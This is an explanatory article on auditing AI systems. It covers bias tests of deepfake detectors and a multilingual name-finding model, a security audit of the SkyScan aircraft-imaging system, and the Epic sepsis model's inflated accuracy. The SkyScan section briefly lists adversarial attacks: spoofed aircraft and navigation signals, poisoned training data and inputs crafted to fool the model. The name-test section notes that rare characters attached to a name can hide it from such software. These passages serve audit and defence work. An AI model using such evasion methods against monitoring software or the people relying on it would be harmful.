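The impact ratio counts every flag, right or wrong. Suppose the model classifies 1,000 clips of White faces and 1,000 of East Asian faces, and 800 in each group are fake, roughly the proportion in this dataset.

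- For White faces, it flags 784 of the fakes and 1 genuine clip, a total of 785.
- For East Asian faces, it flags 794 of the fakes and 6 genuine clips, a total of 800.

The impact ratio is 800 / 785 = 1.02, which passes easily. Six false alarms instead of one barely change the ratio when there are nearly 800 correct flags. Splitting accuracy by group would not have exposed the problem either, because NTechLab was slightly more accurate for East Asian faces than for White ones. It missed fewer fakes of East Asian faces, and most of the clips were fakes.

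The test also singled out the wrong group. NTechLab's model made no mistakes on South Asian faces, yet their ratio is the only one below 0.8. With no mistakes, the share of South Asian clips it flagged was the share that were fake, about 54%, against about 80% for White faces. Hall and Burt interpret the ratio to mean that for every 1,000 deepfakes detected with White faces, the model would detect 694 with South Asian faces. In fact it detected all the South Asian fakes, but the sample contained relatively few of them. Brennen and Ashley were closer to the right explanation when they suspected that the dataset had too few examples.

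The mix of clips matters even more when an analyst uses the tool. If only one in 1,000 of the videos the analyst checked were fake, most of NTechLab's flags would be false alarms, and the same error rates would produce an impact ratio of about 5.5. The model would go from passing easily to failing by a wide margin, even though its behaviour had not changed. Comparing false positive rates is more informative for this task because they do not depend on how many fakes are in the sample.

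Facebook's researchers had already seen that a test set full of fakes could make a detector look better than it would be in practice. Dolhansky and colleagues thought that fewer than one in a million real videos might be deepfakes, so that even a very accurate model would raise more false alarms than correct ones. They proposed a weighted precision,

wP = TP / (TP + α × FP),

where α is how many times more genuine videos there are per fake in real life than in the test. A model with 98 correct flags and one false alarm has a precision of 99%. With α at 100, the value they used, its weighted precision is 98 / (98 + 100), or 49%.

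### How much the bias results prove

The 644% figure is probably based on very few mistakes. Of the 66 actors in the preview dataset, about 9% (roughly six people) were East Asian and 3% (roughly two) were South Asian. Hall and Burt's slides do not give the number of false alarms, but as few as one in each group would fit the ratios. For example, one false alarm in 32 genuine East Asian clips and one in 206 genuine White clips would give a ratio of 6.44. In that case, a second false alarm about a White face would have halved the figure.

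Even if the auditors had labelled every training clip, they would have found only about three false alarms in each group. Facebook generally cut three clips from each recording, so all three false alarms in a group could have come from a single recording of one person. The result is a good reason to run a larger test, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much worse the model performs for East Asian people.

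NTechLab's model missed about 7% of fakes showing Black faces, compared with 2% of those showing White faces. This gap got less attention, but it may be the better-supported finding because the dataset is mostly fakes, so miss rates are based on more clips than error rates on real videos.

The published NTechLab tables also come from training clips, on which the model was about 98% accurate. No contest winner did better than 70% on unseen clips, so the model makes far more mistakes on new videos, and the training clips are a poor guide to which groups those mistakes would harm. The t-tests on NTechLab's training clips were within the acceptable range, but on test clips the average scores for correctly detected fakes differed by 10.67% between White and Black faces and by 11.08% between men and women. Selimsef's accuracy also fell sharply on test clips, though it fell for every group. An auditor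 repeating this work should judge the models on the test clips.

The labels are another weak point. Brennen and Ashley acknowledge that the labels were based on how people looked to the auditors, which may differ from how those people would describe themselves, and that a more diverse team should have done the labelling. With only about six East Asian actors, one wrong label could change the result for the whole group. The categories were also American, although an intelligence analyst would often be looking at foreigners. Results for "East Asian" people reveal little about whether a detector works equally well on people from different parts of China.

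BNH.AI tested only two of the six models, and it tested them separately. An analyst would also see the combined score, but nobody measured its bias. Brennen and Ashley hoped that using several models might cancel out the biases of each, but this would work only if the models made different mistakes.

The four-fifths threshold is borrowed from hiring, where being selected is clearly good. Being flagged by a deepfake detector can be good or bad. A flag protects someone whom a fake video shows taking a bribe, but it discredits a victim's evidence if the video is a genuine recording of police beating them. An impact ratio of 0.7 could therefore mean that a group gets less protection from fakes or that it has fewer false alarms. Adding an upper limit of 1.25 identifies groups that the model flags unusually often, but it still doesn't separate correct flags from false ones.

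Hall defends starting with simple measures, on the grounds that newer ones are harder to explain and lack agreed thresholds. This is a sensible way to start an audit. BNH.AI also compared error rates, which suited the task and revealed what the impact ratio, a poor fit, had missed. But error rate comparisons lacked the impact ratio's established threshold, and their results had the least legal backing because regulators and courts had hardly ever considered them.

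The auditors recommended reducing the bias (for instance, by changing the loss function that guides training), testing the other four models, and repeating the tests while the tool was in use. These recommendations are reasonable given such limited data.

*Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025; the journal misspells Brennen's name) describes a 90-minute exercise at the US National Defense University in 2023. Students played an intelligence agency's response team after someone alleged that FakeFinder was unreliable, just as a video with grave implications had surfaced. They went ahead with the intelligence, and it turned out to be wrong. The article repeats the headline figure, that one model was six times more likely to raise a false alarm about an East Asian face, without mentioning how few people were in the dataset. But it also makes a good argument, which doesn't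 depend on the exact figure, that a detector that fails on certain faces is unreliable for intelligence work even where no discrimination law applies.

### What Facebook's researchers had found

Facebook had better data on this question than the auditors did. Hazirbas and colleagues used *Casual Conversations*, a collection of videos of 3,011 paid participants who gave their own age and gender. Eight raters judged each person's skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). The researchers matched these labels to 4,945 clips from the contest's test set, which none of the models had trained on.

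All five winners had more trouble with the two darkest skin types. NTechLab wrongly flagged 142 genuine clips, and about 44% of these showed people with type V or VI skin, who make up roughly a third of the collection. The paper calls these errors false negatives because it treats "real" as the positive category. If a third of the genuine clips also showed people with these skin types, their false positive rate was about 1.6 times everyone else's. That disparity is real but much smaller than the auditors' figure of 6.4. It does not refute their figure, because skin tone is a different measure from race and many East Asian people have light skin. Oddly, NTechLab was also the most consistent of the five across age, gender and lighting.

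In the study, each of the five winning models wrongly flagged between 141 and 307 genuine clips, but all five flagged only 38 of the same clips. Combining their scores could therefore let the models correct each other and remove many false alarms. But half of those 38 clips showed people with the two darkest skin types, so the mistakes that no combination of these models could fix would still fall disproportionately on them.

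*Casual Conversations* would probably have suited the FakeFinder audit better than the preview dataset. It has more than 45,000 videos, and Facebook allows researchers to use it for evaluation but not for training, so detectors should be less likely to have been trained on it. It has no race labels, so the auditors would have had to group people by skin tone, but they could have counted false alarms across thousands of people.

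### Deepfake detectors since the audit

Later research supports the auditors' general suspicion about bias. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Trinh and Liu tested three popular detectors and found sizable differences in error rates between racial groups. Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, still describe detectors that are highly accurate overall but have much higher false positive rates for some groups.

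Their possible remedy is a training method that repeatedly looks for the groupings of people that are hardest for the model, then pushes it to rely on features that work across all of them. The method also penalises gaps in false positive rates and balances the training examples across six combinations of gender and skin tone. On a benchmark of over a million images, the detector had an AUC above 99%, a false positive rate below 2.5% and the smallest disparity of any method they compared. So a developer may not have to give up much accuracy to make a detector fairer, at least on that benchmark.

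Auditors also now have better test material. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) provides a large, demographically balanced set of videos of people talking and calculates four measures of fairness, including the disparity in false positive rates. Lower values are better on every measure, so auditors can rank detectors, but they still have to decide what value is acceptable.

Detectors often fail on everyone, which is the harder problem. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and researchers from South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University tested 16 leading detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes (CSIRO, 2025). One detector trained on celebrities did much worse on people who were not famous. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy on fakes that circulated on social media in 2024. *Why Does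 Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) reports that detectors scoring up to 99.6% on an older dataset do far worse on fakes that have spread online.

The benchmarks may be part of the explanation. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress to shortcuts, where models learn quirks of a dataset that have little to do with forgery. Such a model can score well without being able to recognise a new kind of fake.

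New kinds of fake have since become common. FakeFinder's models learned to spot a swapped face in an otherwise real video, but AI can now generate the whole video. *DF26* (2026) tested two newer detectors on such videos, using AUC, a measure on which random guessing scores 50%. Their scores fell from 94.3% and 92.3% on an established benchmark to 49.8% and 63.1%.

The results are as bad for videos of crises, which intelligence analysts would care about most. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors, each set to flag 5% of genuine videos. On average, they caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of generated videos, depending on the generator. Flagging videos at random would have caught 5%. A detector that performs this badly would have to fail an audit even if its false positive rates were equal across groups.

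## RoBERTa and SkyScan: auditing a bare model and a system with hardware

IQT Labs next audited RoBERTa, a language model that, unlike FakeFinder, had no clear purpose or user interface. Facebook released it in 2019 as an improved version of Google's BERT, and programmers build it into other software, such as tools that summarise documents or complete sentences. For the audit, published in December 2022, IQT Labs expanded its team with two data scientists, an engineer experienced in quality assurance and a data visualisation expert who had worked on code security.

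Developers usually start from a pretrained copy of such a model, which has learned general patterns of language from a huge amount of text. They then fine-tune it, or train it a little further on examples of one task. Calix and Ben-Joseph note in *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models* that running a fine-tuned model takes three to five lines of code, so many developers use one without knowing much about how it works.

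The auditors kept the framework and the four perspectives of the FakeFinder audit, but they could not ask who might be harmed by a model with no particular use. They therefore imagined an intelligence analyst using it to list everyone named in a set of documents, a task called named entity recognition. Brennen reasoned that a missed name, or false negative, could make an intelligence assessment wrong or destroy the analyst's trust in the tool. The model would be biased if it reliably found English names but missed Russian or Arabic ones.

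### Thirteen novels with new names

The auditors took 13 classic novels in English, including *The Great Gatsby* and *Dracula*, with the mentions of characters already marked. They replaced those mentions at random with names common in one language, so that in the Russian version of *Anne of Green Gables*, Anne might become Ольга or even Сергей. Then they ran XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of the model that someone had fine-tuned to find names, and measured its recall, the share of the names it found. After repeating this for each language, they calculated

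recall ratio = recall for names from that language / recall for English names.

The English run also used substitute names. This was sensible, because the training data may well have mentioned Tom Sawyer many times, and a famous name would have made the baseline unfair.

Calix and Ben-Joseph counted a gap as bias only if it broke the four-fifths rule, which they took to mean a recall more than 20% below or above the English figure. They expected to find bias but found none in any widely spoken language. Calix told Fischer that this "actually initially caused frustration". The team then tested rarer languages, and the model also passed on Finnish, Icelandic and Amis, a language of Taiwan's east coast. It finally failed on names from Saisiyat, the language of a small community in northern Taiwan.

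### The word-fragment hypothesis

Language models split text into fragments called subwords. Calix and Ben-Joseph suspected that the model recognised names mainly by fragments common in names, such as the "son" in Robertson and Peterson, and much less by the grammar of the sentence. Saisiyat names contained fragments that were probably very rare in the training data. Facebook had trained the model on about 2.5 terabytes of text in roughly 100 languages, which did not include Saisiyat.

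If they were right, changing only the spelling of a name should change the result, so they attached an odd Saisiyat fragment to the names from all the other languages and reran the test. Recall fell for every language. When they attached "son" instead, turning Sofía into Sofíason, recall rose. The surrounding sentences stayed the same, so context cannot explain the difference.

Later work on the same model supports this. *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets* (2024) tested XLM-RoBERTa and a multilingual version of BERT on 13 language pairs, each made up of a well-resourced language and a poorly resourced one. A model trained to find names in one language did better in the other when the two languages shared more pieces of names.

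But the fragment that Calix and Ben-Joseph attached consists of a colon, a vertical bar and an apostrophe, and punctuation attached to a name might confuse a name finder whether or not it is rare. A rare fragment made only of letters would have tested the hypothesis better. The "son" result doesn't have this problem, so that half of the experiment is more convincing.

The auditors also tried the fragment on a related model that fills in blanks. They gave it sentences such as "Nina is carefully holding a ___" and passed the completed sentences to another model, which scored their sentiment from -1 (negative) to 1 (positive). With the fragment attached, the average score was negative for names from almost every language except Indonesian. Without it, the average was negative for only a few languages, such as Armenian, Korean and Arabic. IQT Labs listed this among its main findings as a tendency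 to assign negative sentiment to rare names.

This finding is weaker than the one about recall. The name was still in the sentence when the sentiment model scored it, and Calix and Ben-Joseph note that "Satan is carefully holding a baby" gets a very negative score. So the strange spelling may have affected the sentiment model, and RoBERTa may have filled in pleasant words. The auditors could have checked this by putting the same neutral name into every completed sentence before scoring it.

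Calix pointed out that someone posting on social media could attach rare characters to a sensitive name to hide it from such software. He called this "a kind of poisoning", though it doesn't involve tampering with the model's training. He and Ben-Joseph also proposed attaching "son" to names to reduce bias, for instance in software that ranks college applicants. But if "son" helps English names too, the gap between languages could stay as wide as before.

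### How much the name test can show

Calix and Ben-Joseph chose the four-fifths rule because they thought other researchers were calling tiny differences bias when these fell within a model's margin of error. The concern is reasonable, but the rule measures the size of a gap, and ruling out chance would have required a significance test like the one in the FakeFinder audit. The rule is also very lenient here. The table shows the lowest recall another language could have and still pass, for some invented levels of English recall.

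| Recall for English names | Lowest passing recall | English names missed | Other names missed | Ratio of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 20% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 72% | 10% | 28% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 76% | 5% | 24% | 4.8 |

The better the model is at finding English names, the larger the disparity in misses the rule allows. A model could miss nearly five times as many Arabic names as English ones and still count as unbiased.

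Whether that matters depends on the analyst's documents. Suppose the model finds 72% of mentions and someone's name comes up three times. If the misses were independent, the model would leave that person off the list only about 2% of the time (0.28³). But if the hypothesis about fragments is correct, the misses are not independent, because a name has the same spelling each time. The model would tend to miss the same people, and further mentions would do little to help the analyst find them.

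The auditors also kept adding languages until one failed, which makes a chance finding more likely. If a fair model had a 5% chance of failing on any one language, the chance of at least one failure in 14 languages would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The real risk was probably lower, since random variation would rarely push recall down by a fifth across 13 novels. But a short list of names would raise the risk, because repeating one odd name hundreds of times doesn't provide hundreds of independent tests. The follow-up experiment is the best answer to this objection, because a fluke in the Saisiyat run would not have made recall fall when the auditors attached a Saisiyat fragment to Spanish or Russian names.

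A pass on this test also applies only to this task. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022), in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair across Languages?*, ran a different test on XLM-RoBERTa and two other multilingual models and did find disparities between groups of people. The models performed almost equally well for all groups in Spanish but very unequally in German. The novels were also in English, so the audit measured how well the model finds a Russian name in an English sentence, and an analyst working with Russian documents would need another test.

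Fischer asked whether auditors should test all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. No team could do that in a few months. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that the debate about auditing has focused on access to models and neglected how much data and computing power auditors need. Access was no obstacle with RoBERTa, which anyone can download. The auditors could have chosen languages more systematically, starting with those in the analyst's documents and then, once they had a hypothesis, picking languages whose names break into the rarest fragments. Amis passed despite having few speakers, so the number of speakers does not reliably predict which languages will fail.

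### Ethics and security without a product

The ethics review was harder than the bias test. "What are the ethical implications of a model in the abstract?" Brennen asked Fischer, comparing the exercise to judging the ethics of a hammer. For FakeFinder, the auditors had filled in an ethical matrix with a row for each affected group, but nobody can list the people a model will affect when its use is unspecified. They got around this partly by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for cases involving language models and building a matrix from those. These cases gave them realistic harms to consider, but other systems had caused those harms in other settings.

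Ashley, who handled security, had a similar problem and solved it by picking software that people were likely to use with RoBERTa. He chose Jupyter Notebook, a program for writing and running code in a web browser. Millions of people use it, including the data scientists at IQT Labs, and criminals had recently targeted it with ransomware. In April 2022 he set out to reproduce a known attack on an older version to show how an intruder could compromise a tool during development.

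When the attack did not work as expected, Ashley investigated and found that the program gave access to files it was supposed to keep hidden. In some set-ups, this would let an intruder read or change sensitive data. He reported the flaw privately and designed the repair with the program's maintainers, in a process that took seven weeks. He later realised that he had been running the original attack incorrectly, and he says in IQT Labs' account of the discovery that he would never have noticed the flaw otherwise.

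This was probably the audit's most useful result for the general public, and it had very little to do with RoBERTa. The flaw would have equally exposed a scientist using the notebook to plot rainfall, but not a company running RoBERTa through other software. Another team following the same plan might easily have found nothing, so the discovery is poor evidence that the method reliably finds such flaws, but it does support Brennen's advice to examine the software around a model.

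### SkyScan: when the system includes a camera and a radio

The third audit covered SkyScan, which IQT Labs had built to produce labelled photographs of aircraft without paying people to label them. Most planes broadcast their position and altitude by radio. According to the project's documentation, *SkyScan*, a cheap receiver picks up these signals, a small computer works out where the nearest plane should be in the sky, and a motorised camera turns towards it and takes a picture. The system matches each picture with the plane's identity, and developers can use the pictures to train a model that recognises types of aircraft.

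FakeFinder and RoBERTa are entirely software, but SkyScan also has outdoor equipment that receives signals from its surroundings, which gives an attacker more ways to attack it. *IQT Labs releases audit report of SkyScan* describes how Ashley, Brennen and colleagues sorted the hardware risks into technical, mechanical and architectural ones, then designed and carried out ten attacks to judge how serious the risks were. Some attacks imitated satellite navigation or aircraft signals. Others corrupted the training data, fooled the trained model, or interfered with data moving between parts of the system. Brennen says the team could do some of this only because one member knew hardware well and worked with a colleague on attacks that combined hardware and software.

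Automatic labelling makes false signals especially troublesome. If someone imitates a plane's broadcast, the system may photograph one aircraft and label it as another. Developers normally take their test set from the same collection as their training set, so if the false labels follow a consistent pattern, both sets will contain it. A model that learned the wrong labels would then get a high accuracy score for repeating them.

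SkyScan's image collection can be skewed even when nobody attacks it. The auditors examined how this bias could carry over to a model trained on the images. A camera that follows the nearest broadcasting plane will photograph the local airport's usual traffic over and over. It will photograph aircraft that have switched off their signals only by chance, though these may be the ones an intelligence analyst cares about most.

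### Should auditors examine the model or its use?

Brennen drew the lesson "Audit the use case, not (just) the model" from these audits, and told Fischer that the team would most likely stick to tools and systems in future. An auditor can count a model's false negatives without knowing its purpose, but needs to know the purpose to judge how many are too many. Safety engineers have long assessed systems for a specific use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather.

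The same text can also be harmless or harmful depending on how someone uses it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a phishing email is usually an ordinary email asking someone to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a model that refused to write any phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. They accept a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

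Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) go further on fairness, arguing in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that no general-purpose language model can be fair in all its uses. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, so removing such information to make a model fair for one task can make it worse for another. Combining two fair models does not guarantee a fair system either. Anthis and colleagues admit that they have not proved their claim mathematically. An auditor can still show that a model is badly unfair at a given task, even if nobody can show that it is fair at all of them.

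There is also experimental evidence against testing models apart from their intended use. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested seven models on three standard tests for stereotypes about gender and occupation, and on three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and English lessons. The least biased model on the standard tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. The study covers only one type of bias and seven models, but a company that used the standard tests to choose a model for writing children's stories would have had little reason to trust its choice.

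The makers of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses, let alone audit them. People downloaded four versions of RoBERTa about 27 million times in one month of 2023. Many of those downloads were probably automatic repeats, but if even one in a thousand was a separate use, there would be 27,000 uses. If nobody tested the model itself, the firms using it would have to find the same flaw separately, and most couldn't afford an audit like Brennen's. A developer that finds the flaw before release can fix it for all of them.

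Some abilities, such as evading human control, are also worrying in almost any setting. McDermid and colleagues give this example as a typical concern about the most advanced models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) concludes that audits of the model itself give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, although they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Cullen O'Keefe's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules for either are unhelpful.

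The case for auditing each use of a model is stronger when the question is whether to approve a system, because a passing score on one task is weak evidence of how the model will do on another. But a test of the model can be enough to reject it, or to warn everyone who builds on it. The Saisiyat result is such a warning. It would matter a great deal to an analyst studying Taiwan's indigenous communities and hardly at all to one reading company reports from Texas, and each can decide what to do about it. *Auditing LLMs*, by Mökander and others, proposes a similar compromise, with separate audits of the developer's governance, the model and its applications.

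Auditors can also sample uses they cannot list. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examined whether ChatGPT responds differently to users depending on their first names, since people may use a chatbot to write their own résumé more often than to screen other people's. With hundreds of millions of users, small differences could reinforce stereotypes without any one person noticing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) recommends that auditors keep checking after release for uses nobody anticipated. Both approaches need records of how people use a system. A chatbot's developer has these records, but the developer of a freely downloadable model like RoBERTa mostly does not.

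### Turning the name test into a standard

Each of the three audits took months and covered one system. In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) tried to make the name test reusable. Brennen co-wrote the paper with people from IQT Labs and the Digital Safety Research Institute at UL, a product-testing organisation. The group proposed an "evaluation authority", a trusted body that keeps a set of tests and runs them on any model a developer submits. In *A Practitioner's Perspective*, Chadda (2023) used the slogan "Consumer Reports" for AI models, after the American magazine that tests household goods.

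The developer uploads a model, the authority runs it on the hidden list of names, and a report gives only summary results. Secrecy is the main difference from an ordinary benchmark. Developers who can see the test names can train a model on them and raise its score without making it better at finding other names. The same infrastructure can also run new tests added after a failure. For example, Facebook's moderation system once missed terrorist propaganda in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili. Chadda and colleagues suggest collecting posts that the system should have caught and testing every later version on them. They suspect that poor name recognition contributed to the failure, but they couldn't check because they had no access to Facebook's system.

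Hiding the data prevents outsiders from checking whether the names are well chosen, which matters because the test's most striking result came from one small language. Developers whose models fail also get little help in finding out why. Secrecy also doesn't stop a determined developer from submitting dozens of versions and keeping the one that scores best, so the authority would have to limit attempts or replace the names from time to time. IQT Labs had already released *daisybell*, an open-source scanner based on the RoBERTa audit, so developers could practise on something similar.

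As a demonstration, Chadda and colleagues compared three models that find names, including a version of XLM-RoBERTa. They did not say which was best or set a pass mark, because they thought it hard to defend any threshold or to recommend a model without knowing its use. They hoped that published comparisons would make companies compete on safety. Competition might well improve the models, but the best model in a comparison can still be unfit for the job. An organisation choosing a model would have to decide for itself how many missed names it could tolerate, and in which languages.

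## Two hospital algorithms that looked accurate

Hospitals buy many of their prediction tools from software companies and often use them without first testing them on their own patients. Two tools widely used in US hospitals had scored well in ordinary tests. One was meant to give early warning of a deadly illness, but much of its apparent accuracy came from cases that doctors had already spotted. The other accurately predicted how much patients' care would cost, but it was meant to find the patients who most needed help.

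### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic built the model on data from three healthcare organisations and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

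Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, which had not supplied any of Epic's data. They reviewed the records of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63.

Michigan's alerts went off at a score of 6 or more. The published totals give these counts at that cut-off:

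| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model's recall was 33%, so it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Its accuracy at this cut-off was 80%, while a model that never raised an alert would have scored 93%.

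An Epic spokesperson quoted by TechTarget argued that clinicians recognise many septic patients anyway, and that the model is meant to find the harder cases early. In the study, the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts. Helping 183 people in less than a year would be worth many unnecessary checks. But about seven in eight alerts were for patients without sepsis, so staff might stop paying attention. The study also could not show whether an alert would have changed anyone's treatment.

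Epic also objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. But Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have meant fewer alerts but even more missed cases, and it would not have changed the AUC.

### How a developer's score can be too high

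Epic's definition of sepsis is one reason the model's reported accuracy was inflated. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, doctors recognise and bill for 70, and a model flags 56 of those 70 and none of the other 30. Its recall is 80% among the billed cases but 56% among all the patients with sepsis. The billing data classes the 30 missed patients as healthy, so the model's failure to flag them is counted as correct. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

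Timing can inflate measured performance even more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital system. They kept the patients and the definition of sepsis the same and changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Recall | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
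| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model uses antibiotics as one of its inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the risk score can rise, and a test that includes this later score will count it as a successful prediction. Researchers call this label leakage, and it is a serious problem for sepsis because in 85% of the cases at Michigan, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

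Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Hospitals have less information about a patient early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and background information, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

The AUC of 0.47 may also slightly understate the Epic model's skill. The researchers used each patient's highest score from the period they counted. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours after admission, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. If the researchers counted the whole stay for patients without sepsis, as they appear to have done, those patients had many more chances to get a high score. That could push the AUC below 0.5 even for a model with a little skill.

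Alerts also came late outside Michigan. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied two county emergency departments in Texas and found that the median alert gave staff zero minutes of warning.

Moving a model to a new hospital can also reveal that its score was inflated, because patients and working habits differ. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran Epic's original model at four health systems, using the same definition and timing rule at each. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. An earlier comparison (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*) found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. A developer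 that tests on simpler cases will therefore get a higher score than the model can achieve at a large referral hospital.

The 2021 study changed the definition, the timing and the hospital at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the gap between Epic's figures and 0.63. But the model reached 0.87 at Michigan when every score was counted, which is above Epic's range, so the new hospital alone was not enough to produce a bad result.

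### Testing on local data before use

A hospital could have found these problems by testing the model on its own patients before turning on the alerts. The software would calculate scores for a few months without showing them to staff. An analyst would then compare the scores from before the first relevant order with cases of sepsis identified by an agreed clinical definition. The analyst would report the recall at the planned cut-off and the number of patients staff would have to check per case. If that number were above five, say, the committee in charge of the system would leave the alerts off. The original model would have failed this test at Michigan, where the number was eight.

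Five checks per case is an arbitrary limit, and a hospital with more nurses might accept ten. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 60% of alerts should be right, which is fewer than two checks per case. Neither version of Epic's model has come close to that in these studies.

The rule about timing matters as much as using local data. An analyst at Michigan who counted every score, whatever its timing, would have got 0.87 and probably recommended the model. The test need not be expensive, either. Michigan's software had already stored the scores during normal care, so the researchers only had to retrieve and analyse them (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

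### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, addresses some of the earlier criticisms, and lets each hospital adjust it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The 2026 study by Wong, Currey and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital visits, including emergency visits, at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. To compare them fairly, the researchers chose a cut-off for each that would find 60% of the sepsis cases.

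| Health system | AUC | AUC before clinicians acted | Cut-off needed | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. It also still performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted, which suggests that it relies much less on doctors' suspicions. Epic's own tests had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a reasonable guide.

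The cut-offs are the best reason to keep testing locally. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's cut-off of 37 would find far fewer than 60% of its cases, even with the same model and software.

The last column also affects how many patients benefit. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a standard blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model's recall was 60% among the remaining 70%, so it found about 42% of all cases.

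False alarms remain common. At these cut-offs, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another outside test of the new version, reports an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once but only 0.62 when each individual prediction counts. The first figure reflects whether patients who develop sepsis reach higher scores at some point. The second comes closer to measuring what a nurse looking at the current score needs to know, which is whether the patient is in danger now.

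None of these tests measured whether the model saves lives. At one hospital, the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after staff started using the original version as a screening test. That was a simple before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in care may explain some or all of the change.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The second algorithm did what its developer had trained it to do, so better timing and local data would not have exposed its fault. Health systems used it to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Tools of this kind assess about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates.

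For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records from a large academic hospital. Outside researchers can rarely get this data. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. If a patient's risk score was above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified them for the programme. It asked doctors to consider patients above the 55th percentile.

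At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

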